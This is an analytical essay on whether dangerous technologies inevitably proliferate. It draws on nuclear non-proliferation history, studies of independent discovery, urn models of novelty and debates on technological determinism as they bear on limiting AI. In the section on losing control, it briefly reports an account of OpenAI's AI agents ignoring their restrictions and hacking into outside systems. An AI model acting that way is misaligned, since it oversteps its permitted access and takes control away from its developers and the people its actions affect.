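# Can dangerous technologies be controlled once they exist? Complexity theory, nuclear proliferation and limits on AI

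## The claim that dangerous technology always spreads

Since 1945 governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and some people now want to do something similar with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A common objection is that once somebody has built a dangerous technology, others will eventually get it, whatever governments do. This objection is related to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies adjust to it. People who make the objection cite the history of nuclear weapons and the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts, no single part in control, and behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts.

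*The Innovation Trap*, an essay published in Quillette in March 2026, makes this claim at length and attributes four characteristics to technological development. First, innovation is relentless because profit, rivalry and national security all reward it. Second, "inevitable proliferation" puts technologies in many hands, including malign ones. Third, every powerful technology is dual-use, able to help or harm. Fourth, there is "deployment without reversal", since nobody can recall a technology after its release. According to the essay, these characteristics reinforce each other in a cycle that moves faster than regulation. Its main historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States meant to keep to itself in 1945 but the Soviet Union duplicated within four years. It argues that AI should be even harder to contain, because chips and data-centre parts circulate far more freely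 than the materials for a bomb, and because copying or retraining a model is much easier than building a weapons plant.

The essay makes more careful claims than its headings suggest. Its author calls the four characteristics conjectures that have survived scrutiny, grants that treaties "can slow proliferation", and thinks regulation is essential if AI is as risky as many experts warn. The author claims that no regulatory regime has ever completely contained a powerful technology, which leaves room for partial success. Yet the author also expects a global ban on AI to be unenforceable from the start, which comes close to saying that limits are hopeless.

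In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) reports hearing a blunter version of this claim from both industry and government, that they could not stop even if they wanted to because of the race with China. He calls this a myth. The AI start-up Mechanize goes further in an essay that treats the course of technology as largely fixed in advance.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

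1. Nobody can unlearn that a technology is feasible.
2. Many actors (states, companies, armed groups) have reasons to want it.
3. No one controls all of these actors.
4. So the technology spreads.
5. So limits on it are useless.

The first three steps are hard to deny outright, though the second and third are matters of degree. The argument first goes wrong at step 4, because an actor can know that a weapon is possible, want it badly, answer to no higher authority, and still fail to build it. Step 5 assumes that a limit is worth something only if it holds completely and forever, but burglary laws are considered worthwhile even though burglaries still happen.

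People who accept step 4 also draw different conclusions from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of nuclear comparisons, describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. He thinks that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with the security of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He concludes that nobody should put off work on AI safety until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leading team would have very little time for it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that capable AI hackers and virologists will become widely available, and they therefore want to keep such capabilities away from rogue actors.

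### Three strengths of the claim

"It always spreads" can mean at least three things:

- Weak: someone else will eventually have it.
- Middle: most actors who want it will have it.
- Strong: no policy changes who has it or when.

Limits are useless only if the strong version of the claim is true, meaning that controls change neither how many governments get a technology nor how soon. Most of the evidence offered supports the weak version, that someone else eventually gets it. Suppose ten governments want some weapon. Without controls, all ten build it within ten years. With controls, only one builds it, after thirty years. An observer who checks only whether anyone else got the weapon will conclude that it spread regardless, and will miss that controls stopped nine governments and delayed the tenth by at least twenty years.

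The Soviet and North Korean bombs are both evidence of this limited kind. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2020) writes in *Double or Nothing?* that North Korea needed 20 to 25 years to develop nuclear weapons despite being a prime target of export controls. Its case shows that a determined state can eventually succeed, but not how long it would have taken if suppliers had sold it whatever it asked for.

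Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* also grants the weak claim that a country willing to make the necessary sacrifices would, with time and luck, succeed. But only nine states have the bomb, which the article explains by saying that the vast majority weighed the drawbacks and benefits and decided against it. This explanation undercuts step 2, since fewer states wanted the weapon than could have pursued it. It also undercuts the view that the low number is due entirely to treaties, because states that never wanted the bomb didn't need to be stopped. It leaves open how much the rules contributed to the drawbacks that governments weighed, and the strong claim holds only if they contributed nothing.

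### Losing control by spread and by accident

"Control" is also ambiguous. Rhodes asks who is in control and answers with two kinds of story. In one, AI agents at OpenAI ignored their restrictions and hacked into outside systems, so the company lost control of technology it still had. In the other, Houthi rebels in Yemen used AI to imitate an enemy commander's voice and order his troops to retreat. The Houthis were new users, and the technology worked as they intended.

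The claim that dangerous technology always spreads is about cases like the Houthis. Whether a developer can keep its own system within bounds is a separate matter, and a world with a single AI developer could still fail at it. But spread can raise the risk of accidents even when none of the new holders means any harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists proliferation among the factors that worsen other risks, because wide access to AI systems that can assist with AI research would let more actors do frontier development and make a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

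### What a bomb needs and what an AI model needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. When a neutron hits an atom of this material, the atom can split and release more neutrons, which split other atoms in a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Enrichment plants usually use centrifuges, rotors that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Operators draw off the lighter gas and feed it into the next centrifuge. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Reactors turn part of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the spent fuel in a step known as reprocessing.

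The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) summarises its aims as preventing proliferation, promoting complete disarmament and encouraging cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty has 191 parties (Lederer, 2026, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*), but Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it. In May 2026 a review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes this to a dispute between the United States and Iran over language faulting Iran. The 2022 conference broke down over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the 2015 one over a proposed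 conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. A failed review does not end the treaty, but experts cited by Geo News think it loses legitimacy each time.

Export controls work alongside the treaty. As Montgomery describes them in the 2020 paper, a group of supplier countries draws up a "trigger list" of items that a weapons programme could use. Each country voluntarily passes its own rules against selling those items to suspect buyers and enforces them with export certificates, border checks and police work. The system depends on physically intercepting goods, so it works much better for centrifuge parts than for digital files.

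A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long series of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, given enough computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes vastly more compute than running it once. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

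The defenders' best argument is the contrast with uranium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, a 2025 paper comparing AI with nuclear technology, notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are out. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the same point using "excludability", the economist's word for how far access to a resource can be restricted, and concludes that AI is less excludable than nuclear technology. "Deployment without reversal" is almost literally true of an open-weight model, because the developer can take down its own copy but everyone who downloaded the file keeps theirs. It is less true of nuclear weapons, since South Africa built some and gave them up, though no other state has given up weapons that were truly its own. Chips and data centres fall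 in between. They are physical and expensive, but people make and sell them on a scale that nobody allows for plutonium.

### Four stages of spread

Building a weapon takes a good deal of work, even for someone who has the blueprints. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery uses "spread" to mean the whole process and divides it into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

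| Stage | What happens | What limits spread at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation |
| Adoption | They put it into production or widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity of the technology, unsuitable organisations, weak capacity to absorb new methods |
| Integration | They alter their existing systems to incorporate it | Complexity of those systems, poor governance, lack of domestic manufacturing, weak strategic motivation |
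| Stabilization | Other actors try to contain the spread or roll it back | Norms, confidence-building measures, distinction strategies, arms control |

Most claims of inevitability are about the diffusion stage. In the 2020 paper, Montgomery lists four ways an actor can acquire a technology: buy it, beg for it, steal it or copy it. The actor usually gets a device or a set of instructions, and often only part of one.

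Adopting the technology then requires tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A design may also require things its new owner lacks, such as precision engineers or a domestic aluminium industry. Access can even set a programme back, because the recipient commits itself to an approach it cannot carry out. Montgomery finds this pattern among the customers of the Pakistani smuggler A.Q. Khan.

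At the integration stage, what a programme has already built often holds it back. A country that has organised its work around gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method that pushes uranium gas through membranes, may struggle to switch to centrifuges. A programme may also stall because the government never wanted the weapon enough. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored the option but went no further, and Brazil and Argentina went only slightly further. Montgomery thinks weak motivation was a significant influence in each case, while admitting that motivation is hard to study.

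Outsiders again carry out stabilization. A state can use "distinction strategies" to show that its use of a dual-use technology is civilian, for instance by accepting intrusive monitoring or by staying dependent on foreign suppliers. Proliferation, meaning that one more actor has a working dangerous capability, normally requires completing adoption and integration, but Step 4 of the argument treats diffusion as if it were already proliferation.

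Even where all the stages go smoothly, the effect of the original leak may be small. Montgomery argues in a 2020 paper that the result should be compared with what the actor would have built without help. China had planned to use plutonium in its first bomb but switched to enriched uranium after Soviet assistance. Later analysis suggests that it could have tested its own plutonium bomb at around the same time. Any claim that a control achieved nothing, or a great deal, likewise depends on what would have happened without it.

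Montgomery expects new technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on nuclear proliferation because they help inspectors as well as smugglers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 2025 simulation study, gives more cause for concern. Its scenarios range from one in which the technologies that help proliferators level off to one in which they grow almost exponentially and remove key constraints, while detection improves only in steps. Simulations like this explore possible outcomes but are weak evidence that those outcomes will occur.

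Both works are about AI as an aid to building bombs. When the AI model is itself the dangerous capability, the middle stages look shorter, though they do not vanish, because a complete file of weights can be run without the tacit knowledge of the people who trained the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), find that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails its invention by decades. (They use "diffusion" to mean wide adoption, which is nearly the opposite of Montgomery's meaning.) But a hospital's caution does not slow a criminal group, so the lag could be much shorter for dangerous uses.

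### Three meanings of "complexity"

Complexity turns up on both sides of the argument, and the word covers three unrelated ideas.

Computational complexity is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how the effort needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A lock with *n* dials of ten digits has 10ⁿ settings. Finding the right one by trial takes at most 10,000 attempts with four dials and 100 million with eight, while checking one setting still takes only a glance at each dial. Such results matter a great deal for encryption, but they have no direct bearing on how soon a second country will have working centrifuges.

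Design complexity, meaning how many of a technology's parts or decisions depend on one another, hinders its spread. Montgomery points out that mistakes in a complicated technology are easy to make and hard to diagnose. The examples include producing fissile material, manufacturing weapons and shrinking warheads.

Defenders of this claim usually have complex systems in mind, and the relevant system here is the world of states, firms and researchers rather than the bomb. *Conflict in a Nonlinear World*, a lecture by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, lists six features of such systems: many components, dense causal links among them, openness to outside events, combined effects that differ from the sum of the separate ones, effects out of proportion to their causes, and a course that depends on many factors, some of them unknowable. A clock may have thousands of parts, but it is complicated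 rather than complex because its range of behaviour is narrow and predictable.

Dense links produce feedback, in which a change loops back to affect whatever started it. Positive feedback amplifies the change and negative feedback dampens it. The self-reinforcing cycle in the Quillette essay is positive feedback. Montgomery sees mostly negative feedback in the nuclear record. He calls it "quasi-homeostasis", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When someone finds a new way to get the bomb, others tighten controls, and the overall balance moves less than the first shock would suggest. Both accounts describe complex systems, so knowing that a system is complex is not enough to show which one fits.

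People who study complexity do not generally conclude that governing is futile either. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues (2024), in *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI*, draw on the field for recommendations about access to AI, international stability and legal liability. According to Homer-Dixon, a system's path becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, which should count against a confident forecast of universal spread as much as against a confident forecast of control. Someone who thinks spread is inevitable can reply that the general trend is predictable even though the details are not, much as gas fills a room although nobody can follow a single molecule. That reply works only if something pushes technology in one direction whichever person or country moves first. The reason usually given is that if one group does not invent something, another soon will.

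## Independent rediscovery of the same technology

Inventors mostly combine things that already exist, which is the basis for expecting that someone else would soon find whatever one inventor missed. The economist Brian Arthur calls this combinatorial evolution in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*. In his account, a technology consists of parts that are themselves technologies, and once it works it can become a part of later ones. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, all of which engineers had already built for other purposes. When the parts exist and many people know about them, several people may hit on the same combination.

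The history of technology fits this account fairly well. A writer for Asterisk has mapped more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and found that nearly all of them descend from something earlier. In one of the odder links, a French astronomer in 1874 borrowed the rotating mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera that could photograph Venus crossing the sun. His device inspired a camera shaped like a gun, which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera.

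### How often two people make the same discovery

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases. He also noticed that people had independently described the phenomenon many times since the early nineteenth century, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

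Merton thought that independent rediscovery was the rule and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. He explained them, in the words of the historian of science John Hedley Brooke, as "merely forestalled multiples". Scientists who learn that a rival has published give up the search, so the second discovery never happens. This is plausible, since scientists worry a great deal about being first. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because even a discovery made only once counts as one that would have been made twice.

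Critics also harshly attacked the 1922 paper for its vagueness about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Its dates weaken the case that rediscovery comes quickly. Ogburn and Thomas included Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, which they dated to 1865 and which other botanists rediscovered in 1900. They credited the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes and, more than eighteen centuries later, to Simon Stevin in 1608.

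Above all, a list of discoveries made twice gives no rate, because nobody has counted the discoveries made once. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects studies that tried to count both:

- In 1966 a survey asked 1,947 academics about their current project, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to it. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.
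- Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually deposit their results in a confidential database before publication. This gives a nearly complete record of who was working on what. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked out 2.9% of the proteins.
- Until 2013 the US patent office held proceedings to decide which of two applicants had invented something first. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%.

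Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If others have a 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in the next twenty years is between 54% and 67%. So for a typical paper, someone else probably would not have made the discovery soon.

Dangerous technologies are more important than the typical paper, however, and Clancy finds that people are more likely to duplicate important work. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that central ideas are fairly robust, since someone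 else would probably find them, but minor ones are not. The ideas most likely to go undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

Scientists have also worked on different things when isolated from each other. The First World War cut scientists in the two camps off from each other's journals, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. One Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and after the Iron Curtain fell he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, Clancy doubts that renewed contact transformed the overall quality of mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

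These rates probably understate governments' incentive to reproduce a weapon. A scientist gains little by repeating someone else's result, but a government has more reason to build a weapon once a rival has it. A public demonstration also removes doubt about whether the weapon can work. On the other hand, the studies count only ideas, and a government that has worked out the principle of a bomb still has to produce the material for it. Like a leak, independent rediscovery gets an actor through the diffusion stage, but adoption and integration still have to follow.

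### A mathematical model of novelty

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that someone could reach in one step by modifying or recombining what already exists. Each step brings more things within reach, so the adjacent possible keeps growing. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues turned this idea into a model with testable predictions.

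The model is an urn full of coloured balls. Each colour stands for something a person might come across or create, such as a word, a song or an invention. The contents of the urn represent what could happen next, and the sequence of draws represents what did happen. Each round has up to three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back along with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes familiar things likelier to come up again.
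3. If that colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

Suppose the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. The first draw is red. Red goes back with two more reds, and because red is new, two new colours go in as well, say yellow and purple. The urn now holds seven balls, three of them red, so the chance that the next draw is a new colour is 4/7. If red comes up again, two more reds go in but no new colours do, and the chance of a new colour falls to 4/9. If purple comes up after that, two more colours go in that were not in the urn at the start.

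The third step represents the adjacent possible. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older one, Hoppe's urn, in which new colours also appear but one novelty does not lead to another. The number of different colours in Hoppe's urn grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, while in the model of Tria and colleagues it grows faster. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours after N draws is roughly proportional to N^(ν/ρ). In the example ν/ρ is one half, so a hundred times as many draws yield about ten times as many colours. If ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to the number of draws.

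Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of words in texts, songs that people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on websites. In all four, the number of different items grew as a power of the length of the record, with an exponent below one, as the model predicts when ν is smaller than ρ. Related items also clustered more in the real records than in randomly shuffled copies. The simple urn doesn't produce this clustering, but a second version does, by sorting colours into related groups and making a draw from the current group more likely.

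This is decent evidence that one novelty tends to lead to another, but the model describes novelty in general, not weapons in particular. In the music data, a novelty is a listener playing a song for the first time, even if the band recorded it decades earlier. Tria and colleagues say they leave the process of invention in a "black box", and they present the application to technology as speculation. The model also has only one sequence of draws, with no rival drawing from a second urn, no cost of drawing and no authority removing balls, so it cannot be used to predict when a second country will make the same discovery as the first.

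The adjacent possible also limits which technologies are within reach. Tria and colleagues point out that video sharing could not have caught on when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. The same reasoning applies to individual countries. A state that already makes precision rotors may be one step away from centrifuges, while a state that doesn't may be many steps away, even if scientists in both have read the same papers.

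### From possible to inevitable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in several works, including *The Future of Humanity*. It states that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* adds the condition that scientific and technological development must not cease.

Someone can accept the conjecture and still think that export controls work, because the conjecture is weaker than it seems. "Eventually" could mean ten years or ten thousand. A capability counts as obtained even if a single government has it and keeps it from everyone else, so the conjecture could be true in a world with no proliferation. It also applies only if development continues, and a catastrophe or a very thorough ban could end development.

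The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, defends a much stronger view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They say the "tech tree", the order in which each technology depends on earlier ones, is "discovered, not forged", and they compare humanity to a stream that will eventually reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

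They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. A more recent example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in 2023. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. The second kind of evidence is convergence between societies that had no contact. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been separated from those of the Spanish for more than 10,000 years.

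The GPT-4 example supports the argument less than it appears to, because it suggests that an invention follows soon after its last missing ingredient becomes available. If so, anyone who can restrict that ingredient can affect when the invention arrives. Compute can be restricted, since companies manufacture it and governments can tax or withhold it.

Barnett and colleagues anticipate an objection based on nuclear energy, which regulators in the United States nearly ended. They reply that a technology with good substitutes is easy to give up, and a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. They say the true test is a technology that does something nothing else can, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but it would take decades or centuries to give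 anyone an edge and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though delaying or regulating it may be possible.

If delay is possible, as this conclusion implies, then policy changes who has a technology at a given time, and the strong version of the claim that technology always spreads is false. Barnett and colleagues describe the one real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate it, which makes sense only if effort affects the timing.

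### Unused inventions

*Technocalvinism*, a reply by Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes the history. Its title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. Drago's best example comes from the same region that Barnett and colleagues chose. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

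The Asterisk article gives a humbler example, the hourglass. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, and water clocks, which work on a similar principle, are much older. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, well over a thousand years after both technologies existed and some decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe.

Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, uses "strategic latency" for technologies that could give an advantage but that nobody exploits. He notes that the Soviet Union and the United States both tried to turn mind-altering drugs into weapons and then abandoned the programmes. Many countries have had the means to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and nearly all decided against it. Davis therefore thinks access to the technology has not been the main limiting factor, though he doesn't claim the restraint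 will last.

His observation is relevant to the test Barnett and colleagues proposed. They count the states that built nuclear weapons, and those cases do show that some governments will go to great lengths for an overwhelming advantage. But a fair test would also count the states that could have built them and didn't.

A defender of inevitability can answer most of these examples by saying that the technology arrived eventually, as the wheel did in Mexico. Drago responds that a claim with no time limit cannot be wrong. He also thinks defenders shift from claiming that technologies in general appear as soon as the conditions are right to claiming this only of technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He worries that people will then judge which technologies were decisive by which ones got built, and conclude that any left unused must not have mattered much.

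The stream metaphor can fairly be called unfalsifiable, but that criticism is too harsh for the narrower claim, because people can try to assess in advance whether a technology would give a "quick, overwhelming advantage". Barnett and colleagues also named a test case. But that case doesn't clearly support their claim, and they have a ready explanation for cloning, the case that most obviously counts against it.

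Drago also argues that people can steer technological development. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors funded its development until it could. This shows that a determined effort can change the order in which technologies mature, contrary to the claim that the order is fixed. However, the effort took decades, and this approach is less useful against a technology with no substitute.

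Other critics accept more of the determinist picture. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, observes that although water runs downhill, a great deal of it is in lakes and glaciers miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. It adds that how an inevitable outcome comes about also matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. The AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when a civilisation that became better at acting deliberately could choose which technologies to develop and in what order.

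### Decisive moments and stable patterns

Another critic of the Mechanize essay disputes inevitability on different grounds, arguing that a few people and moments influence history far more than the rest. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He was right, and if he had followed protocol, there might have been a nuclear war. The critic says that if history depends on events like this, small differences accumulate and lead to different outcomes.

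Sensitivity to small events makes any confident forecast hard to justify, including a forecast that a technology will spread. Anyone who argues that complexity makes spread inevitable has to show that spread is one of the outcomes small events don't change.

If someone runs the urn model a thousand times with the same ρ and ν, the number of different colours will follow much the same curve every time, but the most common colour will vary because it depends on a few lucky early draws. Clancy's evidence suggests that real research is somewhat similar, and that important results depend less on chance when several groups are pursuing them. An individual matters more where hardly anyone else is looking. ChatGPT may be an example, since Drago says that most people at OpenAI did not expect it to succeed.

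Petrov's decision is hard for either side to use as an example. It concerned the use of an existing weapon, so it provides little evidence about whether others would have invented it. But a different decision might have led to the kind of collapse that is an exception to the completion conjecture.

It may well be part of the stable pattern that some other country will eventually have the same technology. The country, the year and the kind of government look much more like details, and these details are mostly what governments care about when they make policy.

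### What the rate of rediscovery changes

An outcome can be almost certain even when its timing is unpredictable. Suppose one laboratory has found a dangerous technique and kept it secret, and ten others are looking for it without sharing results. Each of the ten makes the discovery at random at a rate of 0.05 a year. Because they search independently, their rates add up to 0.5 a year. At a constant rate λ, the chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−λt), and the average wait for the first success is 1/λ.

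After three years, the chance that none of the ten laboratories has found the technique is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. If a restriction removes five laboratories from the search, the combined rate halves to 0.25 a year. The chance that the technique is still unfound after three years then rises to e^(−0.75), or about 47%, and the average wait doubles from two years to four. For comparison, the last column of the table uses a rate of 0.025 a year, close to Clancy's figure for ordinary research.

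| Years since the first discovery | Still no rediscovery at 0.5 a year | At 0.25 a year | At 0.025 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 98% |
| 3 | 22% | 47% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 8% | 78% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 61% |

Rediscovery within twenty years is close to certain with either five or ten laboratories. The restriction delays rediscovery by two years on average, and whether that delay justifies the restriction depends on what people do with the time.

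The gain could easily be smaller. If researchers from the closed laboratories move to the open ones, the combined rate may hardly fall. The rate may also climb as parts get cheaper and knowledge accumulates. Suppose it doubles every year. Then halving it returns it to its level a year earlier, so the restriction delays rediscovery by at most about a year, however long the search would otherwise have taken. A restriction therefore delays rediscovery longer in a slow-moving field than in a fast-moving one.

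If all ten laboratories have a constant success rate of 0.05 a year each, the first succeeds after two years on average, the fifth after about thirteen, and the last after about fifty-nine. Independent rediscovery alone therefore produces a second holder quickly but takes much longer to reach everyone, so the weak claim, that someone else will have the technology, can come true well before the middle claim, that most actors who want it will. Theft, sale and imitation can be much faster, which is one reason why the Soviet bomb of 1949, built with the help of spies, is poor evidence about rediscovery. The calculation also assumes that all ten laboratories keep searching until they succeed, which they will do only if somebody has a reason to keep paying them.

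## Many rivals and no common authority

A government may build a weapon it would rather nobody had, because a neighbour might build it first and no higher authority can order both to stop. With dozens of governments in this position, the argument goes, at least one will always go ahead. Rivalry is probably a stronger mechanism than rediscovery, because it can give a government a reason to pay for the factories, while rediscovery only provides the knowledge of what to build.

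### Dafoe on competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked out a careful version of this idea in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He restated it in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Critics of determinism often say that a technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

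Dafoe reasons that many groups can ignore a new technology as long as everyone else does. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen without a war, because leaders can see the danger coming. He compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another.

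Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars disagree so much about determinism. Those who study a single invention closely see people arguing, changing their minds and hitting dead ends, so they conclude that people choose their technology. Those who compare societies over centuries find regular trends and conclude the opposite. Both can be right about what they study. Dafoe compares them to two groups of scientists, one that explains ripples by the wind and another that notices the water rises and falls with the moon.

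Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. He says they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly two hundred years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government took over and sent people abroad to learn Western industrial methods. Dafoe concludes that Japan could keep to its choice only until the West forced a different one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had delayed this, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom.

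Japan's experience is good evidence that a country can't ignore military technology forever while powerful outsiders develop it. But Japan gave up guns on its own, without an agreement that the Western powers would do the same, and those powers were trying to open Japan to trade rather than keep technology from it. The case therefore provides little evidence about what happens when rivals limit themselves together or when suppliers refuse to sell. The delay also lasted two hundred years, which is very long by policymakers' standards.

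The theory also requires that the technology give a real advantage in the rivals' contest, that the rivals be able to reach each other, and that the contest be fierce enough to punish those who abstain. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. When all these conditions hold, he allows that rivals may either adopt the technology or abstain and lose out to a group that has adopted it. In the second case, the technology comes to dominate without any additional group acquiring it.

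Competition also does not always reward whoever moves fastest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article on rivalry over AI, disputes the assumption that oversight weakens a country's security. It argues that the advantage worth having is the ability to develop and use a powerful technology while managing its risks. This argument is more convincing for accidents that would hurt the developer than for risks that fall mostly on others.

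Long relationships can change the incentives as well. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* compares two ways of learning to play a game in which each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. Players who learn only from their own gains do best if they have little time to learn. With more than about 60 learning steps, a small group using a less selfish rule can drive selfish learning out of the population. States are not simulated players, but the claim that somebody will always break ranks holds only if they would gain by it, and that depends partly on how long the parties expect to deal with each other.

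### Fifty states and one weapon

The argument from numbers seems to need no theory of competition. Suppose that fifty states each have a 1% chance of acquiring some weapon each year, independently. Over ten years that makes 500 chances, and the probability that none succeeds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So the probability that at least one state gets the weapon is over 99%, even though each state would most likely go without it.

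The result depends heavily on the yearly chance, which is made up.

| Yearly chance for each state | At least one new holder within ten years | Average number of new holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 4.8 |
| 0.5% | 92% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.5 |

At 0.1% a year, the most likely result is that nobody acquires the weapon. Even at 1%, about 45 of the fifty states still don't have it after ten years. Halving the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5% barely changes the middle column, but it halves the average number of new holders.

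The calculation also assumes that the fifty states' odds are independent, but many of the same events affect all of them. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the level of competition among states affects how willing their leaders are to speed up the adoption of technology. If so, the odds for all fifty rise in a tense decade and fall in a calm one. A treaty can also link their odds if each government's restraint depends on the others keeping to it.

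Suppose there is an even chance that a treaty holds for the whole decade. If it holds, each state's yearly chance is 0.1%. If it collapses, each state's yearly chance is 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the probability of at least one new holder is now about 70% instead of 99%. New holders are concentrated in the decades when the treaty collapses, with an average of almost nine per decade. A calculation that treats linked odds as independent therefore understates both the chance that no state acquires the weapon and the chance that many do.

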